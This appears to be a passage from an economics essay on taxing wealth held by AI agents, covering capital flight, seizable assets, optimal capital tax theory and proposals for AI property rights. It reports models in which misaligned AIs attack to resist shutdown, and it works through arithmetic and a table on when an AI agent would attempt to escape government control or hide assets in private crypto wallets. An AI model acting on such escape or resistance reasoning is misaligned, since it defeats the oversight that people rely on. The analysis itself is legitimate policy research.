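Investors usually shift capital abroad by letting a factory wear out and building the next one in another country, rather than by moving the factory itself. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen much faster after full automation, because new investment will be larger relative to existing capital. They imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country then has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5 percent return, or within a year at a 100 percent return.

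Short-lived equipment has the same effect even when returns are low. If an investor's capital consisted of $100 million of chips in each country, and the chips lost 30 percent of their value a year, then after one year at a 5 percent return the investor would have $70 million in the high-tax country and $140 million in the low-tax one.

Trammell and Patel add that factories now have to be near workers with the right skills, but robot factories could go almost anywhere, at least until natural resources became scarce. New technology might also let a lot of capital operate at sea or in space, beyond any country's territory. They conclude that if countries keep competing for capital, the tax rate that raises the most revenue will probably be even lower than it is today. The rate needed to offset an agent's growth advantage would probably be higher than today's, so a government acting alone would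 probably need a reason other than revenue to set it.

Trammell and Patel also worry about who would enforce a global tax. Havens have small economies today because they have small populations, so large countries can punish them easily, as the United States did with Swiss banks. If capital alone can produce growth, the country that attracts the most of it might soon outgrow all the others combined and threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions. If a haven had 1 percent of the world's capital and its stock grew 30 percentage points faster than everyone else's, it would have half after about 15 years. Other countries would need to act well before then. Trammell and Patel see some hope that AI will make it easier to detect countries that break an agreement and to commit to punishing them.

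Economists already disagree about how much coordination a capital tax needs. In Transformer's article on taxing AI, Spencer Bastani argues that capital would flee without global coordination, and he does not expect countries to coordinate. Bogenschneider replies that high-tax countries already have far more capital and economic activity than low-tax ones. That is a fair point about the present, but high-tax countries attract capital partly because they have skilled workers and rich customers. If Trammell and Patel are right, full automation would make those workers much less important.

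### What stays in place

AI still depends on physical equipment. A large data center takes a year or more to build and may wait several more for a grid connection, so an owner facing a new tax cannot quickly move it, and the government can tax what is already there. But the equipment loses value quickly. If chips lose 30 percent of their value each year and the owner never replaces them, a yearly 10 percent tax would collect about a third of their initial value in total, and only 17 percent of the tax base would be left after five years.

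A government could tax a data center's metered electricity and water, though Faivre and Cen note that it is hard to tell how much of that use is for AI. They warn that companies might respond by moving computation abroad. Users rarely notice which country a model runs in.

A tax on chips would be harder to avoid by moving capital abroad. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips in large numbers, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. A few governments could therefore collect the tax before the chips reached their buyers, including buyers in havens. In a rough precedent, Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses. However, the tax would apply to every buyer unless governments could tell which ones were expansionist agents,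 and it would become easier to avoid once other countries could make advanced chips.

Customers also stay in place, which gives large countries some power. A firm would accept a heavy tax on its sales in Europe as long as selling there remained profitable. This power would fade if AI-run firms came to do most of their business with one another.

Capital moved to sea or into space would still be partly within governments' reach. Ships sail under a national flag, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives a country jurisdiction over the satellites it registers. An owner could register an orbital data center in a tax haven, but for now it would still depend on rockets, chips and ground stations from other countries.

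### What a tax office can find and seize

A tax office needs to know that an asset exists and to be able to seize it if the owner refuses to pay. Assets differ greatly in how easy they are to find and seize.

| Asset | How officials can find it | How they can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and power plants | Land registers and electricity meters | Seize and sell the property |
| Chips and robots | Purchase records, customs data and power use | Seize them before the owner ships them abroad |
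| Bank deposits and listed shares | Reports from banks and brokers | Order the bank or broker to freeze and pay |
| Payments from customers | Invoices and card records | Make the customer withhold the tax |
| Crypto held on an exchange | Reports from the exchange | Order the exchange to freeze and pay |
| Crypto in a private wallet | Public records of transactions, usually without names | Obtain the private key |
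| Software and model weights | Company accounts, if the company is honest | Seize a copy, which leaves other copies working |

An AI that held only software and crypto in private wallets would be the hardest owner to tax. Officials could not threaten it with prison, and nobody else might know the key. But they might still find the key, as American investigators did in 2022 when they decrypted a file of private keys in a suspect's online storage account and seized about $3.6 billion in bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex. An AI also has to keep its key on some computer, and whoever controls that computer might be able to copy the key. The companies that issue the main dollar-backed tokens can freeze them in any wallet, so an AI trying to avoid the tax could not safely hold those tokens.

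Such an agent would also need computing power. If it rented chips, the government could require the cloud company to identify its customers and withhold tax from their payments, as banks in some countries already do with interest. This would limit what the agent could do with its wealth in that country, but like any compute tax, it would have little effect on an agent that needs little computing power.

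Bitcoin's price may rise, but it earns no profit. An agent that wanted the returns of a growing AI economy would have to own machines, land or shares in companies, all of which are located in some jurisdiction. Hidden wealth overtakes visible wealth only if it can keep earning high returns while hidden. A government that taxed productive assets where they were located, whoever owned them, could reduce those returns without finding the agent's wallet. The agent could still escape the tax by investing in a haven that hosted its machines without asking who owned them, so how well a tax on AI-held wealth works depends most on how many machines such havens can attract.

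## What would the tax cost in growth and in the cooperation of AI agents?

Even if no haven would take an agent's machines, a heavy tax on AI-held wealth would leave less capital to produce future income, and it might make agents less willing to obey the law.

### The argument for not taxing capital

In the mid-1980s the economists Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley separately concluded that governments should eventually stop taxing capital. One common explanation is that the burden of such a tax compounds. Suppose savings earn 5 percent a year and a 40 percent tax on that return reduces it to 3 percent. A dollar saved for 30 years grows to $2.43 instead of $4.32, as if the saver had paid a 78 percent sales tax when spending the money. Over 100 years, the equivalent sales tax is 584 percent.

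Korinek and Lockwood prove a similar result for an economy in which people own the capital. A government can abolish its capital income tax, raise its consumption tax and adjust its tax on wages so that revenue and the reward for working stay the same. People can then be better off because the tax system no longer penalizes saving. However, if evasion limits the consumption tax, some capital income tax is worth having, because a small one reduces inequality noticeably and barely distorts saving.

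Chamley and Judd both assume that owners live forever. Critics consider this unrealistic for people, but it suits an AI agent. In Judd's main model, one class owns all the capital and does no work. The other class works, saves nothing and receives the tax revenue.

*Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (Straub and Werning, 2020) shows that even these models do not imply a zero tax. Judd's proof assumed that the economy settles into a steady state, but whether it does depends on how owners react to news of future taxes. If owners are fairly unwilling to shift consumption between years, they respond to a future tax by spending less and saving more now. Many economists consider this case the more realistic one. The extra capital raises wages and revenue in the meantime, so a government that cares only about workers does best to promise taxes that keep rising. In one of the paper's examples, the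 yearly tax ends up at about 85 percent of wealth and return combined. If owners shift their consumption more readily, the best tax does fall to zero, but this can take centuries.

Between these cases, owners save a constant share of their wealth and the long-run tax is 1 − β, where β is the discount factor. This equals Korinek and Lockwood's basic harvesting rate and doesn't depend on how much the owners save. With a β of 0.95, the tax takes 5 percent of wealth and return combined. For an owner who saves 95 percent of what remains after tax, that is about half of the yearly return. For an owner who saves everything, Straub and Werning's formulas imply that it is the entire return. Their model has diminishing returns, so beyond some point workers gain nothing from further accumulation. Only a tax equal to the entire return stops an owner who saves everything from accumulating past that point.

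Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, argues that both extreme results come from an oddity in the mathematics of infinity and matter little for actual policy. That seems a fair warning about tax rates that apply centuries from now, and it makes the zero-tax result a weak objection to taxing an AI agent over the next few decades.

### When the owner's spending does nothing for people

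The usual case against taxing capital assumes that people save to consume more later, and a consumption tax can raise revenue when they do. An AI that uses its capital only for its own goals may never spend it on consumption, so Korinek and Lockwood conclude that people have to tax the capital itself, including its ordinary return.

A wealth tax also does less damage than usual in the harvesting model, where it doesn't change the share of output that the AI reinvests. A tax on the AI's own spending would be better if the government could levy one, or if people benefited from that spending. The model leaves out the AI's own welfare, so anyone who thinks an AI can be harmed would count its losses as a further harm.

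### How much growth would be lost?

In today's economy, a lower saving rate reduces output but does not permanently reduce growth, which comes mostly from better technology. Trammell and Patel point out that saving would determine the growth rate in a fully automated economy, where machines can build more machines. A capital tax would therefore reduce future output much more than it does now.

Suppose everyone permanently saves a quarter less. In a textbook economy where capital earns a third of income, output eventually settles about 13 percent below what it would have been. In an automated economy that would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year, the same cut reduces growth to 15 percent. After about 14 years, output is 8 times its starting level instead of 16 times. After 28 years, it is a quarter of what it would have been.

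These figures assume that the tax slows the growth of all capital and that people spend the revenue. A tax on a single agent lowers total growth much less while the agent is small. If the agent owns a tenth of all capital, a 15 percent wealth tax on it lowers total growth by 1.5 percentage points at first. If people instead save the revenue and earn the same return as the agent, total growth does not fall. But if the agent earns a higher return than they do, the tax slows growth even when they save all the revenue.

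Trammell and Patel think a progressive capital tax would be "worth doing anyway" for anyone who wants to limit inequality, because they see essentially no other way to do it. A consumption tax could equalize what people buy, but only redistributing capital would keep control over production widely shared. If sharing control isn't a goal, they write, the state might as well own all the capital and share the proceeds equally. They also expect one of today's arguments for low taxes, the need to reward hard work and entrepreneurship, to disappear.

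Zvi Mowshowitz is less troubled by unequal wealth as long as everyone has plenty, though he accepts that wealth can turn into political power. He notes that a very small tax could support everyone in such a rich economy. After 14 years of 20 percent growth, about 6 percent of output would equal everything the economy produced at the start. A government that only wanted to prevent poverty would therefore have no reason to accept slower growth from an offsetting tax, which makes sense only as a way to limit the agent's power.

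Mowshowitz also questions the idea that robots will work just as well at any tax rate. They might work as hard, but whoever directs them would choose different projects. An expansionist agent would choose the investment that grew fastest after tax, which might be a less productive one that the tax office undervalued.

### Would workers bear the tax?

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) argues that workers would pay for a capital tax through lower wages. Savers need some minimum return to put off spending, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. If a tax pushes their return below that, they save less until capital becomes scarce enough for the after-tax return to recover. Workers then have less equipment and earn less.

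Suppose savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax and capital earns a third of income. A 20 percent tax on that return means capital has to earn 5 percent before tax. In a standard model without depreciation, the capital stock eventually shrinks by 28 percent and wages fall by 11 percent. Even if the government gives workers all the revenue, they end up nearly 2 percent worse off than without the tax.

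Albrecht adds that a tax shrinks the capital stock more when machines can easily replace workers. He therefore sees a tension in Trammell and Patel's argument, because the conditions that let capital accumulate explosively are also the ones in which a tax shrinks it most. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital, but they could still avoid the tax by not saving.

Mowshowitz replies that this analysis misses the scenario Trammell and Patel describe, in which machines have already replaced labor and there are no wages left to reduce. He is right about that endpoint, but Albrecht is mostly concerned with the decades before it and doubts that the economy will ever reach it. AI hardware may lose 30 percent of its value a year, so investors would need a return of about 33 percent before depreciation to keep accumulating. If returns eventually fell below that, capital's share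 of income might settle at 70 or 80 percent, and workers would still earn wages that the tax could reduce.

Albrecht's argument applies less well to an expansionist agent, which would not consume more if its return fell. If only the agent paid the tax, workers would be protected under his assumption about savers. As the agent's capital shrank, returns would rise above 4 percent, and untaxed savers would build more machines until returns fell back. Total capital and wages would end up where they would have been without the agent, provided other owners could use machines as productively as the agent.

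Workers might still miss out on higher wages under the tax. An untaxed agent would keep building machines even after returns fell below the 4 percent that people require, and the extra machines would raise wages as long as production needed workers.

### Why agents with property might keep the peace

The standard models assume that taxpayers obey the law. An AI agent might instead try to put itself permanently beyond the government's reach, or use force.

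Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model relations between people and misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals that people do not want, as a prisoner's dilemma. Under current law, an AI company has good reason to shut down or retrain such an AI, and the AI has good reason to resist. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

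Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough to keep AIs from attacking. Such a right only transfers value from people to AIs, so people would be tempted to withdraw it later. It also works only for some payoffs. In their example, an AI with this right gets 1,500 by obeying its owners and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. A tax that took more than 500 of the 1,500 would make attacking the better choice.

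Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. People might trade computing power for a cure for cancer, leaving both sides better off. Courts can enforce deals of this size, and the prospect of many more deals makes peace worth more than an attack. Salib and Goldstein also think AIs need these rights before governments can impose legal duties on them, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has little to fear from further punishment. The same reasoning applies to a duty to pay tax.

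This argument requires people to have something that AIs want to buy. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works at the AI training company Mechanize, makes a case that would hold even if people did no work and lived off their investments. He argues that AIs with property would leave people's property alone for fear that their own would be taken next. He compares this to Alaska, whose wealth the other 49 states could seize by changing the Constitution. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterward.

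In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), host Daniel Filan objects that AIs could take property only from those who no longer produce anything, so productive AIs would have no reason to worry. Assadi replies that newer AIs will eventually make the productive ones obsolete too, so they would not want to set that precedent. His argument depends on AI continuing to improve and on older AIs being unable to upgrade themselves indefinitely.

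Assadi acknowledges that his argument fails if a single AI surpasses everyone else or if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly. An expansionist agent that kept its growth advantage for long enough could surpass everyone else, and once it owned nearly everything, it would have nobody to fear. A tax that stopped any one agent from becoming dominant would therefore help preserve the conditions for peace that Assadi describes.

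Whether agents would see the tax as expropriation probably depends on how predictable it is. Assadi notes that property is extremely secure in the Nordic countries, which suggests that high taxes and secure property can coexist. A tax on AIs alone that legislators kept raising would be harder to distinguish from gradual confiscation. Assadi also describes how the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees in the 1830s, which made other tribes less willing to trust its offers. A government that promised agents a stable rate and then raised it might lose their trust in the same way.

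### When would an escape attempt pay?

The following comparison is simple arithmetic, not a published estimate. Suppose an agent's wealth grows at rate g before tax. The agent can pay a wealth tax at rate w for the next T years, or make one attempt to move itself and all its assets out of the government's reach. The attempt succeeds with probability p, after which the agent pays no tax. If the attempt fails, the government takes everything.

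Paying the tax multiplies the agent's wealth by e^((g − w)T). Attempting to escape multiplies it by p·e^(gT) on average. An agent that only wants the highest expected wealth will therefore attempt to escape when

w > ln(1/p)/T

An agent's growth rate does not affect whether trying to escape the tax is worthwhile, because a fast-growing agent gains more from escaping but also has more to lose. With a 50 percent chance of success and a 30-year horizon, the attempt is worthwhile if the tax is above 2.3 percent a year.

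An agent that follows the Kelly rule would be more careful, and would never accept any risk of losing everything. But suppose it could keep 1 percent of its wealth after a failed attempt and would go on paying the tax. It would then attempt to escape when

w > ((1 − p)/p)·ln(100)/T

The table shows the tax rate above which each agent would make the attempt, with a 30-year horizon.

| Chance of success | Agent that maximizes expected wealth | Agent that follows the Kelly rule |
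|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 15% |
| 10% | 7.7% | Over 100% |
| 1% | 15% | Over 100% |

Under a 15 percent tax, which offsets the growth advantage in the earlier example, the careful agent would try to escape only if its chance of success were above about 50 percent. Under a 3 percent tax, it would need a chance of about 84 percent. The other agent would need a chance of only about 1 percent under the 15 percent tax and 41 percent under the 3 percent tax.

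A longer horizon makes both agents less tolerant of the tax. Over 100 years, every rate in the table falls by 70 percent. The patience that makes an expansionist agent accumulate so much would therefore also make it more willing to risk an escape.

Gains from trade with people, by contrast, raise the tax an agent would tolerate. If escaping cut the agent off from customers, suppliers and courts and so lowered its growth by 5 percentage points, every rate in the table would rise by 5 points. This roughly quantifies Salib and Goldstein's argument. Even an agent certain that its escape would succeed would pay up to what those gains were worth, but no more, which is one answer to Weinzierl's question of why AIs beyond human control would allow a tax at all.

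The comparison leaves out the option of waiting. An agent that expected to become more capable could pay the tax for now and try to escape later, when its chances were better. It would also consider future tax increases, so a low initial rate would do little to keep its cooperation if it knew that legislators planned to raise the rate to 15 percent.

### Would property rights speed up accumulation?

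The rights that give agents a reason to cooperate also let them keep and reinvest what they earn. Mowshowitz objects to Assadi's proposal for this reason. He expects AIs that are allowed to own capital to end up with all of it, though he grants that AIs without property would find it hard to do business at all. Assadi's proposal would protect what people own but not stop their share of total wealth from shrinking.

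An offsetting tax would address the shrinking share and still leave an agent with a lot to lose. If a 15 percent wealth tax lowers the agent's growth from 30 percent to everyone else's 15, its wealth still multiplies about 90 times in 30 years, compared with about 8,100 times without the tax. How the agent weighs these outcomes depends on its attitude to risk, as the table shows. Developers who wanted agents to accept such a tax would therefore have reason to build cautious ones.

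### Taxing only the largest AI-held fortunes

As a compromise, a government could tax only AI-held fortunes above a high threshold, such as $1 billion. Most agents would pay nothing and so would keep their full reward for working and trading within the law. If Assadi is right about what agents fear, poorer agents might support the tax, since an agent that came to dominate the economy could take their property too. The tax would also slow growth less than a tax on all AI-held wealth.

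The largest agents would be more willing to pay if the threshold rose over time. In the earlier example, a 25 percent tax on wealth above $1 billion stops an agent that grows at 20 percent a year from growing past $5 billion. At that ceiling, the tax takes 20 percent of its whole fortune each year, and the careful agent would try to escape if its chance of success were above 43 percent. If the threshold instead rose by 5 percent a year along with everyone else's wealth, the agent could keep growing at that rate, and it would try to escape only if its chance of success were above about 51 percent.

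Under the compromise, the tax would no longer control how much wealth AI agents hold in total, even if no agent split its fortune to avoid the tax. If new agents kept appearing below the threshold, AI's share of all wealth could keep rising without any single agent becoming dominant.

A high threshold also delays the tax until an agent is rich, when it can pay for better lawyers, security and hiding places. A lower threshold would reach agents while the government could still seize their assets easily, but it would tax many agents that would never become a threat.
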